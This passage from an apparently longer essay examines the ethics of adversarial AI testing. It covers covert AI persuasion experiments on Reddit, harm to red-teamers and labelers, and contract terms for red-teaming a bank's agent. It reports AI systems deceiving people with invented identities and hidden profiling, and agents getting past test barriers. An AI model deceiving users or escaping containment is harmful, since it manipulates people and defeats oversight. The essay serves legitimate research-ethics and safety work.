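In the letter withdrawing the paper, Wu and Lu (2021) say they should have approached community leaders first. Asking permission need not have ruined the test, because a few leaders could have approved the experiment without telling the reviewers. Companies do much the same when managers authorize fake phishing emails to staff. Readers of the Linux news site LWN debated this comparison in the comments on *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021). The analogy is imperfect because employees have usually agreed to workplace monitoring, while volunteer maintainers have not. Still, leaders could have set limits and vouched for the researchers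 afterwards. The problem returned in 2026, when AI models under test approached real software maintainers.

IEEE S&P responded by creating an ethics committee that can reject a paper regardless of its technical merit, even if a university board has approved the study.

### AI-written comments on a Reddit forum

On the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. A poster who finds a reply convincing awards it a "delta". Researchers at the University of Zurich used this system to measure how persuasive AI is, without telling anyone on the forum. They describe the design in *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), an extended abstract they circulated anonymously.

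From November 2024 to March 2025, the team's accounts replied to 1,061 posts. The researchers had randomly assigned each post to one of three conditions. In the generic condition, the AI received only the post. In the personalized condition, a second AI used the poster's last 100 posts and comments to guess the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics. In the third condition, a model trained on comments that had earned deltas imitated the forum's style. For each post, the system drafted 16 replies, an AI judge chose the best one, and the account posted it after a delay, typically of about 15 minutes.

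| Source of comments | Share that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI, personalized | 18% | 13–25% |
| AI, generic | 17% | 12–23% |
| AI, community style | 9% | 5–14% |
| Human users | 3% | 2–3% |

These figures cover only 478 posts because the team discarded those that were later deleted. If people were more likely to delete a post after an unconvincing argument, the AI's rates would be too high. The personalized and generic results are also almost identical, so the experiment gives little reason to think that profiling people without their knowledge made the AI more persuasive.

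The accounts also used false identities, including a rape victim, a trauma counselor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analyzed 1,532 of the comments, which Reddit had let the moderators release, and found that 43% claimed some personal identity or experience. The archive does not show which condition each comment came from, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the effect came from invented identities and experiences rather than better arguments.

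The abstract says that the university's ethics committee approved the study, but according to the university, the committee had called the project "exceptionally challenging". It had advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The advice was not binding, a spokesperson said in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The researchers broke the forum's rule against AI-generated comments anyway. In their prompt for the profiling model, they falsely stated that the users had given informed consent and told the model not to worry about ethics or privacy.

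The researchers' best argument was that the test had to be realistic, since paid volunteers in a laboratory know they are being watched and a propagandist's targets do not. The team wrote that "an unaware setting was necessary", as quoted in The Atlantic's *‘The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen’* (2025). They added that the people on this forum had asked for counterarguments, and that a human had checked every comment for harm before it was posted. In its first response, the university also called the risks minimal and the insights important.

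The moderators replied that they often help researchers who approach them first. They objected to the manipulation as well as the secrecy, and contrasted the experiment with OpenAI's work on persuasion, which used a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions without experimenting on its users. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, rejected the idea that deceiving people without consent was low-risk. Sarah Gilbert of Cornell worried that the forum may not be able to serve its purpose if users suspect they are arguing with bots. Both appear in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025).

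The team contacted the moderators in March 2025, after the experiment, and offered to debrief the forum. The moderators wanted an apology and a promise not to publish. The researchers at first refused, and on April 26 the moderators told the forum what had happened. Reddit banned the accounts and announced formal legal demands. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, and its ethics committee promised stricter reviews and coordination with online communities before experiments. The researchers apologized, dropped their plans to publish and stopped using the data, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*. One of them told a colleague that the team was receiving dozens of death threats.

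### How much secrecy a persuasion test needs

Later experiments weaken the claim that the Zurich team had no alternative. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), researchers working with the UK AI Security Institute got informed consent from all participants but did not tell them whether they were talking to a person or an AI. Participants knew they were in a study, but they could not dismiss an argument on the grounds that a machine had written it. For *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), researchers warned participants that some information might be inaccurate and gave corrections to those the AI had tried to convince of a conspiracy theory before they left.

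Neither design shows how people behave when they don't know an experiment is under way. The Zurich researchers were right that this gap matters, but it justifies much less than they did. They could have studied unaware users without inventing a rape victim, and probably without profiling anyone.

Sen, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues (2025), in *Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies*, compare the Linux and Reddit studies to medical challenge trials, in which doctors deliberately infect healthy volunteers. Such trials should be run only if no other method would work, and should use the lowest dose needed to answer the question. By that standard, the Linux study fails because a simulated project was available, and the Reddit study fails mainly because it used a higher dose than it needed.

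### People who appear in a test without taking part

Some people never interact with a test but appear in its material. A tester might name a real journalist in a prompt asking for a smear, clone a politician's voice, or ask for abuse aimed at a religious minority. Even if nobody publishes the result, it may remain in the host's logs.

Invented people are enough when the test concerns something the model would do to anyone. A tester who wants to know whether a model will write a blackmail letter can make up the victim. Invented settings can also make deception safer for participants. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), an AI assistant secretly played down experts' warnings about a flood barrier. The researchers never told participants, even afterwards, but judged the risk low because the city, the barrier and its budget did not exist. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) was more cautious.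 It also used a fictional scenario, but it warned people that it was withholding some details and revealed the AI's hidden incentive at the end. The drawback of invented settings is that people may give up an opinion about an imaginary flood barrier more easily than one about their own city.

Invented names make a test invalid when the model's behavior depends on what it has learned about a real person. A model cannot leak the memorized phone number of a person who doesn't exist, and a filter that blocks fake videos of politicians will not recognize an invented politician. Testers can often use their own details or those of a consenting volunteer instead. Developers can also plant fictional records in the training data and see whether the model repeats them. If the test requires a real politician, the tester can start with a harmless picture, such as the politician giving a speech, rather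 than a fake crime. That may be enough to show whether the filter recognizes the face.

Invented job applicants work well in tests for bias if their names suggest a sex or ethnicity, because the prejudice being tested is against the group. But an invented ethnic group would reveal little about hatred a model has learned from real text, so tests for generated abuse usually have to name real groups.

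Nobody can consent on behalf of such a group, and *The Menlo Report* notes that one member's consent does not cover the others. In a statement about the Reddit study, quoted in *A case for ethical and transparent research experiments*, the Coalition for Independent Technology Research argued that the AI had wronged marginalized groups by misrepresenting them. Testers can still consult members of a group about which abuse matters most, generate no more abusive text than they need, and keep it away from the public. They also need the informed agreement of whoever has to read it.

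An ethics board's approval does not guarantee that a community will accept the work. Minna Lyons of Liverpool John Moores University and her co-authors had approval for a study of an online community, but retracted the paper after it caused distress there.

### Whether the tested model has interests

A few philosophers ask whether a test could also wrong the model. Red teams lie to models, threaten them and subject them to the same abuse thousands of times, which would be cruel if the target could suffer. Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and Toni Sims argue in *Is there a tension between AI safety and AI welfare?* (2025) that the tension is moderately strong. Many safety measures involve deceiving, monitoring, constraining or altering AI systems, which would raise serious ethical questions if done to humans or animals. They recommend looking for measures that serve both safety and welfare, and preparing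 ways to handle the conflicts that remain.

Anthropic included a welfare assessment in its testing of Claude Opus 4 in 2025. The model avoided harmful tasks when it could, and showed what the company called apparent distress when users kept asking for harmful content. Anthropic later let the model end persistently abusive conversations, but stressed that it was highly uncertain whether the model had any moral status. The assessment is weak evidence of suffering, because a model trained on human writing and then trained to refuse harmful requests would probably respond this way whether or not it felt anything.

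Mustafa Suleyman, then head of Microsoft AI, rejected this line of work in *We must build AI for people; not to be a person* (2025). He saw no evidence that current models are conscious. He thought treating them as if they might be was premature and dangerous, partly because it would encourage users' delusions and demands for AI rights.

US research rules protect only living individuals, so they do not require an ethics review for a model's sake. A model's possible interests are also too uncertain to justify skipping a test that could protect people. At most, they are a reason to avoid needless cruelty, such as running thousands more abusive conversations after the result is clear.

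## Testers' exposure to disturbing outputs, from 2022

An adversarial test succeeds when the model produces something it shouldn't, and somebody usually has to read or look at the result, which may be a racist rant, a torture scene or advice on grooming a child. Testers often have to write some of the disturbing material themselves. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) describes how a tester may take on the persona of a harasser or a sex trafficker, work out how that person would get around the safeguards, and then judge how harmful the output is. Testers may have to study such people first. One tester interviewed for *AURA* (Zhang, Amores and colleagues, 2024) read white supremacist blogs to learn the language used there, then brought it back to the team.

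Gillespie and colleagues, all at Microsoft Research, argue that researchers should study red teaming as labor, asking who does it, on what terms and how it may harm them. Their essay draws on earlier research and presents no new data. Salaried employees have job security but may be unable to refuse an assignment. Outside experts sometimes receive prestige or free use of a model instead of money. Volunteers and crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks through online platforms, get only the protection that the organizers choose to provide.

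### Writing abuse and reading it

In *When Testing AI Tests Us*, Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025) argue that writing abusive text carries its own risks. They call this work "interactional labor" because the tester helps create the material and may feel guilty about it. Moral injury is psychologists' term for distress that comes from doing, witnessing or failing to prevent something that violates one's moral beliefs.

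One argument that adversarial testing can harm testers psychologically relies on analogy rather than a study of testers. It draws on research in which veterans who had killed in war had more symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) than other veterans, even after accounting for how much violence each had seen. This is weak evidence about testers, who harm nobody. A closer parallel is a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which participants gave electric shocks to a character they knew was not real. Participants still showed physical signs of stress, though less when the character communicated only by text. Knowing that a victim is imaginary evidently doesn't prevent stress, but the experiment doesn't show that the stress lasts.

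The evidence from content workers is mixed. Zhang and colleagues found in their interviews and survey that the better people were at attacking a model, the worse they could feel about themselves. But when the researchers presented their findings in workshops to 14 content workers, moral injury was among the problems participants were least inclined to recognize. Only one of the 14 described themselves as an AI tester, so the workshops don't settle whether testers experience moral injury.

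In an early red-teaming project, Anthropic thought that reviewing attacks might be riskier for people than writing them. Someone who writes an attack picks the topic and knows roughly what to expect, while a reviewer opens a conversation that a stranger has made as nasty as possible. Anthropic did not compare the two tasks directly. Which one is riskier matters for automation, because automation can take over the writing more easily than it can remove the need to check results.

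### What carries over from content moderation

Researchers know far more about content moderators, who review posts on social media, than about testers. Moderators have developed PTSD, and some have had symptoms long after leaving the job. Pendse and colleagues cite a survey of 188 moderators in which those who saw distressing content more often also reported more distress.

Some of this probably applies to testers, because they see much of the same material. Eight of the nine testers surveyed by Zhang and colleagues dealt with hate speech, and eight dealt with self-harm. Many also share moderators' working conditions, such as short contracts and confidentiality agreements that discourage them from talking about the job.

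Nobody has shown that testers become ill as often as moderators do, and testers' exposure tends to be shorter. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 67 moderators, data labelers and testers in the summer of 2023, and 61% of the group spent 30 to 40 hours a week on content. The nine testers spent a median of 15 hours a week, and 1.5 hours a day without a break. Nightmares and intrusive thoughts were rare across the group. Red teaming has since become more established as a full-time job, so testers' hours may have risen.

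### Anthropic's crowdworkers in 2022

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) gave the first detailed account of how a leading AI company treated paid testers. Anthropic recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States, 307 through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and 17 through Upwork. It told them to "make the AI behave badly" by getting it to give offensive or harmful replies. At each turn, the model gave two replies and the worker picked the more harmful one. Together, the workers produced 38,961 attacks.

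Mechanical Turk workers earned $7.50 to $9.50 for five conversations. Anthropic estimated that they could finish at least two such sets an hour and so earn at least California's minimum wage of $15. Upwork workers earned $20 an hour. Before starting, workers read a specific warning about what they might see. They could choose any topic within their own tolerance. Anthropic also suggested that they take breaks, go for walks and set a personal limit on exposure.

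A separate group of Upwork workers read and rated a sample of 1,000 attacks. Anthropic considered this task riskier, so it took more care. Reviewers could preview a conversation and skip it, were paid at least $20 an hour however much they read, and shared a Slack channel with one another and the research staff.

The paper's reassuring figures come from these reviewers, who rated themselves 0.31 for upset, 0.24 for ashamed and 1.73 for attentive on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 4 (very). But the survey was optional, and Anthropic received only 49 responses, from 15 people. The paper gives no figures for the 324 attackers, reporting only that surveys and informal feedback showed they enjoyed the work and felt no significant negative emotions.

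Even a good survey of the attackers could have missed people who disliked the work, because those people could stop. About 50 workers produced 80% of the attacks, or roughly 600 each. Their enjoyment would be weak evidence of how someone would feel if a manager assigned her that many.

### Outsourced labelers in Kenya

In January 2023, TIME magazine published journalist Billy Perrigo's *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, which described the work of labelers rather than testers. OpenAI needed examples of harmful text to train a filter for ChatGPT, so it hired the outsourcing firm Sama, whose employees in Kenya read and categorized passages about child sexual abuse, torture and suicide.

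Perrigo reported that Sama's workers took home about $1.32 to $2 an hour, while OpenAI's contracts paid Sama $12.50 an hour. The four workers he interviewed all said the job had left them mentally scarred. Workers described reading 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift. They could see counselors, but said the sessions were unhelpful, and rare because of pressure to be productive.

Sama disputed much of this. It put the workload at 70 passages a shift and pay at $1.46 to $3.74 an hour after tax, and said that the $12.50 also had to cover its other costs. It denied that workers were limited to group counseling. OpenAI said it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health care. It said it had understood that Sama limited exposure, offered individual counseling and let workers decline tasks without penalty.

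Four interviews cannot show how many workers suffered, and the two sides disagree about the workload. Still, OpenAI's reply shows how outsourcing can weaken safeguards. OpenAI wanted the labels but relied on its contractor for protections that the workers said were inadequate.

### Interviews and a before-and-after study of testers

For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or worked closely with it, and found that most of the interviewees' companies offered no formal psychological support. One tester said, "we have to take responsibility for maintaining our own mental health". Another team consisted entirely of part-time interns.

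One woman said that her company had gradually moved the testing of pornographic output from men to women. A senior male colleague had said that the images affected his sex life, and men who complained were reassigned or left. Managers considered women more stable and less likely to quit. This is one person's account of one company, and only two of the 17 interviewees were women, but it shows how protecting those who complain can shift the work to people with less power to refuse it.

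Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on testers most directly in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*. They recruited 20 students and graduates of South Korea's regional universities, a group many Koreans look down on, and asked them to make a commercial chatbot insult people like themselves. Each participant spent 45 minutes on the task and filled in psychological questionnaires before and after.

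Participants' distress and negative emotions rose sharply. The average rise in distress was slightly larger than the standard deviation of the individual changes, which is conventionally considered a large effect. Participants also became more conscious of stigma and thought less well of their group's standing, but their personal self-esteem did not change significantly. The researchers recommended follow-up support for five participants whose reactions worried them. One of the five had a pounding heart and found herself passively accepting the insults.

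Yet 14 of the 20 said 45 minutes was too short and were disappointed to stop. People can evidently find this work both upsetting and worthwhile, so a tester's enthusiasm is poor evidence that the work hasn't harmed her.

The study had no control group, so some of the distress may have come from doing a difficult task under observation. Participants who found the task more frustrating did have larger increases in negative emotion. The researchers also took the second measurement immediately afterwards, so it cannot show lasting harm. But the finding still raises a problem for tests of bias, because people who have suffered from a prejudice are often best at recognizing it, and asking for their help exposes them to more of it.

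### Which protections have evidence behind them

Companies and researchers have adopted most protections because they seem sensible or because other professions use them. Few have tested whether these protections improve testers' health.

Informed consent is the most basic protection, but in practice it depends heavily on who writes the task. *Locating Risk* (2025) reports interviews with 23 people who design crowdwork involving sensitive content. Some wrote explicit warnings and others only vague ones. One assumed crowdworkers were already used to what they would see online, while another reviewed the material with colleagues to decide how much was acceptable.

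Warnings may not reduce distress, and research on social media suggests that some warnings increase anxiety beforehand, especially in people who have experienced trauma. The argument for them is that people are entitled to know what they are agreeing to, even if knowing doesn't make the material less distressing. A warning should therefore say "descriptions of child abuse" rather than "sensitive content". Kim and colleagues also screened applicants for symptoms of trauma, excluded seven, and gave them information about counseling.

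The right to decline a topic does little for workers if they lose income by using it. For *Worker Discretion Advised* (2025), Qian, Suh and colleagues held design sessions with 11 crowdworkers, 15 task designers and three platform employees. Some workers wanted filters that would hide certain kinds of task. Others preferred to decide case by case, because a filter might leave them with less work. Task designers worried that too many people would opt out. A platform's product manager admitted that asking workers for their preferences "gives the company or the employer some cover".

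Kim and colleagues promised full pay to anyone who stopped early, and one participant stopped ten minutes before the end. A company could do the same and ensure that declining does not affect a worker's ratings or future assignments. No trial has measured how much these measures improve well-being, but they make consent more genuine.

Some indirect evidence supports limiting exposure time. In the survey by Zhang and colleagues, people with more weekly exposure, or longer stretches without a break, slept worse. The correlations were moderate, and most respondents were moderators or labelers. The survey doesn't establish a safe limit, and poor sleepers might differ from the others in other ways. Kim's results suggest that even 45 minutes can be upsetting. Paying by the hour, as Anthropic paid its reviewers, at least avoids rewarding people for reading faster.

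Image filters have more direct experimental support. *Mitigating Viewer Impact from Disturbing Imagery using AI Filters* (2023) compared ways of altering graphic pictures. A filter that made them look like paintings reduced viewers' negative feelings by 38% on average, compared with 26% for partial blurring and 18% for a colored-drawing effect. The painting filter also made some images unsettling in new ways. The results cover only immediate reactions, so they don't show that filters prevent trauma.

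A filter can also hide what the tester needs to judge. One worker told Zhang and colleagues about relying on black-and-white images, but another had to see pictures unaltered to understand the context. Blurring doesn't help testers who read text. Some of them use prompts that other people have prepared, and one found it reassuring not to have invented them. Using prepared prompts may reduce guilt, but testers still have to read the answers.

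Rotating testers between assignments is mostly a custom. Pendse and colleagues recommend giving testers varied projects, based on advice to social-work managers about preventing exhaustion. Rotation could give testers a rest from the worst material, but it also exposes more people to that material. Rotation works best when the other assignments are harmless, such as testing whether a model can do arithmetic.

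Counseling is common in large companies. Everyone in Zhang's survey said they had access to professional support, but only 72% had used it, including five of the nine testers. One interviewed tester said well-being sessions were "not for vendors". Some moderators fear that a counselor will report them to their employer or not understand the job.

In one study of moderators cited by Pendse and colleagues, those who had counseling available, or who talked to colleagues, reported less distress. Those who used counseling did not report significantly less distress, but the most distressed people may be the most likely to seek it, so this doesn't show that counseling fails. The finding about talking to colleagues gives some support to organized peer groups, where testers could discuss how the work feels without revealing confidential flaws. Gillespie and colleagues criticize the organizers of a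 2023 public red-teaming event at the DEF CON hacking conference for treating the fact that nobody used the on-call therapists as a sign that the event was safe. People may avoid a therapist even when they are distressed.

Pendse and colleagues also borrow from actors, who use "de-roling" exercises to separate themselves from a character. A tester might use a separate account and chat program for attacks, then talk with colleagues about how it felt to play the part. These ideas are plausible and easy to try, but nobody has tested them on red teams.

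Follow-up after a contract ends is the least developed protection, even though symptoms can outlast the work. Kim and colleagues gave participants contact details for free counseling for one week, and nobody reported sustained distress, but a week is short for detecting lasting harm. Pendse and colleagues suggest creating a professional body, modeled on the US actors' union SAG-AFTRA, that could negotiate standards across companies and help contract testers get health insurance.

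### What employers owe, and what moderators' lawsuits have established

The US Occupational Safety and Health Act requires employers to protect their employees from recognized hazards that are likely to cause death or "serious physical harm". This wording does not clearly cover psychological injury. Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 is more helpful to testers because it requires employers to protect employees' health as far as is reasonably practicable, and regulators apply this to mental health. It also gives employers duties toward non-employees whom the business puts at risk.

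Contractor status weakens these protections. The general duty in the US act covers a company's own employees, so a freelance crowdworker usually falls outside it. If a contractor employs the tester, the contractor owes her the duty, but the AI company decides what she reads and how quickly it needs the results. Gillespie and colleagues add that dividing the work among contractors in several countries makes the work harder to trace and labor protections harder to enforce.

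Selena Scola, who moderated Facebook content through a contractor, sued Facebook in California in 2018, saying the work had given her PTSD. Facebook settled in 2020, agreeing to pay current and former moderators $52 million, with at least $1,000 for each. It did not admit wrongdoing, and no court decided whether it had broken a duty to them.

In January 2024 a Barcelona court classified one moderator's psychological illness as a work injury. In September 2024 Kenya's Court of Appeal ruled that Kenyan courts could hear former moderators' claims against Facebook's owner, Meta, even though a contractor had employed the moderators. It did not decide whether Meta was liable.

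A tester could use these cases to argue that AI companies know the risk and cannot avoid liability just by hiring through a contractor. She would still have to prove that her work caused her illness, which may be harder if she spent a few hours a week on several short contracts.

### Whether automation reduces exposure

Automated testing could spare people much of the most disturbing work. One AI model can adopt an abuser's persona and write thousands of attacks while another judges the answers. If Pendse and colleagues are right that writing abuse is especially harmful, having a model write it is a real benefit to testers.

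Automated testing may not reduce the number of outputs that people read. Suppose a tester used to write 20 attacks a day. An automated system now produces 100,000, and the company asks her to check 1% of them. She has 1,000 conversations to read, on topics she didn't choose. Review can also increase exposure without automation. In Anthropic's project, three people read each of the 1,000 sampled attacks, which meant 3,000 readings beyond those of the people who wrote them.

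People may also have to label harmful material to train the automated judges. One tester interviewed by Ren and colleagues called this a "chicken or the egg" dilemma, because the tools that might protect testers depend on someone doing the harmful labeling first. The Kenyan workers did similar labeling to build a filter that would shield ChatGPT's users from such material. A working judge can prevent a great deal of later exposure, but the people it protects may not be the ones who did the labeling.

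In 2023, workers interviewed by Zhang and colleagues were confident that automation could not replace their judgment. Models have improved greatly since then and can now handle many routine cases. Pendse and colleagues warn that the cases left for people may be the strangest and most disturbing. Gillespie and colleagues fear that companies will also spend less on protecting the few reviewers who remain.

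A company can avoid much of this exposure by deciding in advance how many outputs people need to see. It can remove near-duplicates, show reviewers a short neutral summary first, and send them only the cases where automated judges disagree, plus a small random sample to catch mistakes the judges share. To find out whether automation has reduced exposure, the company would have to count the hours that its employees and contractors, including those who label data for the judges, spend reading harmful material.

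## Rules of engagement agreed with system owners, from 2023

From 2023, companies increasingly paid for adversarial testing of AI, and governments began doing it themselves. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to share red-team results with the US government. Days later, the UK launched its AI Safety Institute. President Trump rescinded Biden's order in January 2025, as the Congressional Research Service recounts in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), but the government kept testing models under voluntary agreements. Its testing body, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the standards agency NIST. CAISI announced its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. Agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed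 in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

Informal permission was not enough for this kind of work. Developers often give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards, and they will want a written agreement on who may use such a model and where. An email saying "go ahead and try to break it" is also too vague for testing an agent, because it does not specify whether the agent may write to a real merchant.

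In June 2026, Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directed the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. This gave testers another reason to have signed permission they can show an investigator, although the order did not change what counts as unauthorized access.

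### What each clause prevents

An agreement should first establish who is authorizing the test. A product manager may want her chatbot tested but lack the authority to permit attacks on her company's systems, so a tester who relies on her word may have no permission. The agreement should also name the testers and give start and end dates. Otherwise a subcontractor might test in June under permission the company gave another firm for March.

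The scope clause keeps testers away from systems that belong to someone else. In tests of an agent, it has to cover every system the agent can reach through its tools, as well as those the testers touch directly, because a tester who types only into a chat window can still cause the agent to change a live database.

A clause on methods prevents honest misunderstandings. Without one, a tester might assume that permission to attack an agent includes sending a fake email to the employee who supervises it, or might run an automated attacker overnight and leave the owner with an enormous bill or a crashed service.

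Separate accounts for testers let the owner distinguish a test from a real attack. Without them, the fraud team may spend a night investigating the testers or, worse, mistake a real intruder for one of them.

The parties also need to define a violation. People can usually agree on whether a tester got into a server, but two reviewers can read the same chatbot answer and disagree about whether it is harmful. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes the rules at Scale AI, which sells such tests. Graders rate the request before they see the answer, because a harmless answer can make a malicious request look innocent. They then judge how much closer the answer brought the user to causing harm. If a model writes a working scanner, Scale rates the problem as medium when the user wants to check his own code and critical when the user named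 a target.

How a test defines a violation can change its results. In September 2026 Scale sent 1,849 prompts to six models and counted an answer as a violation only if it was geared toward attack and specific enough to act on. The worst model failed on 44% of the prompts, and the best two on under 1%. The figures would presumably have been higher if Scale had also counted general explanations of how attacks work.

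Stop conditions protect people whom a test reaches by accident. A tester who has just found a way in will want to see how far it goes, so the parties should decide beforehand when she must stop. An agent may keep acting after the tester stops typing, so the owner also needs a way to switch it off, and the emergency contacts must include someone who can do this at any hour. Written limits help only if the technical barriers work, and in several tests in 2026 those barriers did not keep models out of outside companies' systems.

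An incident-notice clause sets how quickly testers must report a problem. Without one, a tester whose agent has emailed 50 of a bank's real customers might spend a day working out what happened before telling the bank, which couldn't warn those customers in the meantime.

Ownership of the results matters because a red team's transcripts can help make a model safer but are also a collection of working attacks. If the agreement does not assign ownership, the testing firm may reuse the transcripts for one of the system owner's rivals, or the owner may be unsure whether it can share them with the model's developer. A publication clause sets out what the testers may disclose to anyone else, and when.

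An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses, for example if an outsider sues. It can save a small testing firm from bankruptcy over a test it ran as agreed, but it cannot prevent a prosecution. An indemnity is also worth only as much as the company giving it can pay.

### Terms for the bank's test

A short set of terms for the bank whose customer-service agent runs on Claude through Amazon's cloud might read as follows, with illustrative numbers.

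1. Authority. The bank's chief security officer authorizes four named testers to carry out this test from March 1 to March 26. They may not start until the bank has attached Anthropic's written approval.
2. In scope. A copy of the customer-service agent, its chat window and tools, and a database of invented customers.
3. Out of scope. Everything else, including the live agent, real customers, merchants, and the systems of Anthropic and AWS.
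4. Methods. Testers may type prompts, upload files and hide instructions in invented emails. They may send up to 50,000 automated prompts. They may not deceive bank staff or try to overload the service.
5. Accounts. Testers use only the eight accounts that the bank creates for them. The bank closes these accounts when the test ends.
6. Violations. The agent fails if it shows one customer's data to another, disputes a charge without the customer's request, or emails an address that the customer did not supply. A rude answer is a minor fault.
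7. Stopping. Testers stop at once if they see a real person's data, if the agent reaches anything outside the test environment, or if the bank, Anthropic or AWS tells them to. They resume only when the bank and whoever called the halt agree in writing. Any tester may decline a topic without losing pay.
8. Contacts. The bank and the firm each staff a phone line throughout the test. The bank's contact can switch off the agent.
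9. Incidents. Testers phone the bank within an hour of an incident and send a written account within a day. The bank informs any outsiders whom the incident affects.
10. Results. The bank owns the findings and transcripts. The firm keeps its general tools and methods.
11. Publication. The firm may publish its findings 90 days after reporting them. The bank may first remove customer data, passwords and working attacks, but not conclusions. Either party may report a flaw in Claude to Anthropic at any time.
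12. Indemnity. The bank covers outsiders' claims over work within these terms. The firm covers claims over work outside them.

Testing a copy of the agent protects real customers, but the copy may differ from the live agent. If the live agent has access to more accounts, for example, the test could miss its worst failure. The bank should compare the two setups before the test begins.

### What the firm needs from Anthropic and AWS

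The bank can give the firm only the rights it has, and Anthropic's usage policy gives the bank no right to jailbreak Claude. A contract generally binds only those who sign it, so an agreement between the bank and the firm cannot waive Anthropic's rules or AWS's. Anthropic cannot give permission on the bank's behalf either, since its approval to jailbreak Claude would not entitle anyone to look into a bank customer's account.

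The firm needs a signed authorization from the bank, a list of systems that the bank confirms it controls, and copies of the approvals from the bank's suppliers. Anthropic's approval should name both the firm and the bank, and specify the accounts, methods and dates. The firm should also ask Anthropic not to suspend those accounts automatically, because a suspension after the first successful attack may end the test. The bank should give the firm a dated copy of AWS's list of services open to testing, and get written permission for any service not on it. Some companies offer standing permission to testers they have not invited, but a firm working for a paying client should not assume that it qualifies.

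If Anthropic refuses or is slow to reply, the firm can still test the bank's own controls by replacing Claude with a simple script that issues harmful commands as a hijacked model would, such as a request for a stranger's balance. This shows whether the controls would contain a compromised agent, without anyone having to jailbreak a model. The test does not measure how easily a customer could hijack Claude.

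### Secrecy, vetoes and lawyers' privilege

Some common clauses protect the owner in ways that harm the public. Secrecy clauses are the easiest of these to defend, because a working jailbreak is most dangerous before anyone has fixed it, and testers with early access to a model learn things that competitors would like to know. For government testing, the Congressional Research Service also warns that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems could make those systems a target.

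But a flaw in Claude may affect many companies that build on Claude, and a tester who has promised the bank secrecy may be unable to warn them. Secrecy can also leave the public dependent on the developer's account of a test. The early agreements that Anthropic and OpenAI signed with NIST did not provide for public transparency about testing, according to the Congressional Research Service. A better clause requires testers to keep the details of an attack secret for a limited time, but lets them alert the model's developer, regulators and anyone in immediate danger straight away.

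An owner's veto over publication is harder to justify because it can keep a finding secret even after the owner has fixed the flaw. The owner can fairly reply that testers make mistakes, and that it knows best which details would endanger its customers. It might also refuse to commission a test if testers could publish without restriction, an objection that has some force where testing is voluntary. But if owners publish flattering results and block the rest, products will look safer than they are. Testers who want repeat business may also soften their reports. The owner can protect most of its legitimate interests with a right to correct errors and remove dangerous details by a fixed deadline.

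Attorney-client privilege lets a company withhold confidential communications with its lawyers from an opponent in court, if the purpose was to get legal advice. Some companies have lawyers commission red-team tests to try to make the reports privileged. TechTarget's *What to know about red team testing and the law* reports a discussion of this tactic at the RSAC security conference in 2026. Kip Boyle, a security consultant, said that privilege could be especially important when a company decides not to fix a flaw, because the finding could become damning evidence in a later lawsuit. David Patariu, an attorney, said that a company has to seek legal advice before testing begins, and that claiming privilege afterwards would "look like you're just trying to hide the documents".

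The argument for privilege is that testers write more frankly, and companies look harder for flaws, when they don't expect a plaintiff to read the report. In Boyle's example, though, customers have a strong claim to see the evidence if the bank knows that its agent leaks account balances and does nothing. Lawyers trying to preserve privilege may also keep the report from engineers who could fix the flaw.

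Legal privilege is less reliable than companies might hope. In US courts it protects communications, not the underlying facts, so an engineer may still have to testify that she knew about a leak. A company that wants credit for careful testing also has to show what it did, and Patariu expects regulators and boards to ask for documentation. In *Legal Issues on Red Teaming in Artificial Intelligence*, the law firm CMS says a Slovenian court would probably ask whether the testing was part of preparing legal advice, though it found no case law. CMS also warns that plaintiffs could pursue outside testers. A company can avoid much of the conflict between privilege and disclosure by separating the technical report, which engineers and regulators need, from its lawyers' advice about liability, which has a better claim to privilege.

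### What EU law and the EU code require

Since August 2, 2025, Article 55 of the EU AI Act has required providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to conduct and document adversarial testing. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. European plaintiffs can use a developer's red-team records against it, which might tempt developers not covered by Article 55 to keep none.

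The law firm CMS suggests that a company that builds a public chatbot on a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk would also have to comply with Article 55 of the EU AI Act. That reading seems too broad. A bank that builds its chatbot on Claude may be the provider of an AI system, but Article 55 applies to providers of models.

The expectation that developers use outside testers comes from the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), not from Article 55 of the EU AI Act. The code is a voluntary way for developers to meet their duties under the act, as CSET explains. According to the think tank interface, mandatory outside assessment was arguably the most contentious measure during the drafting.

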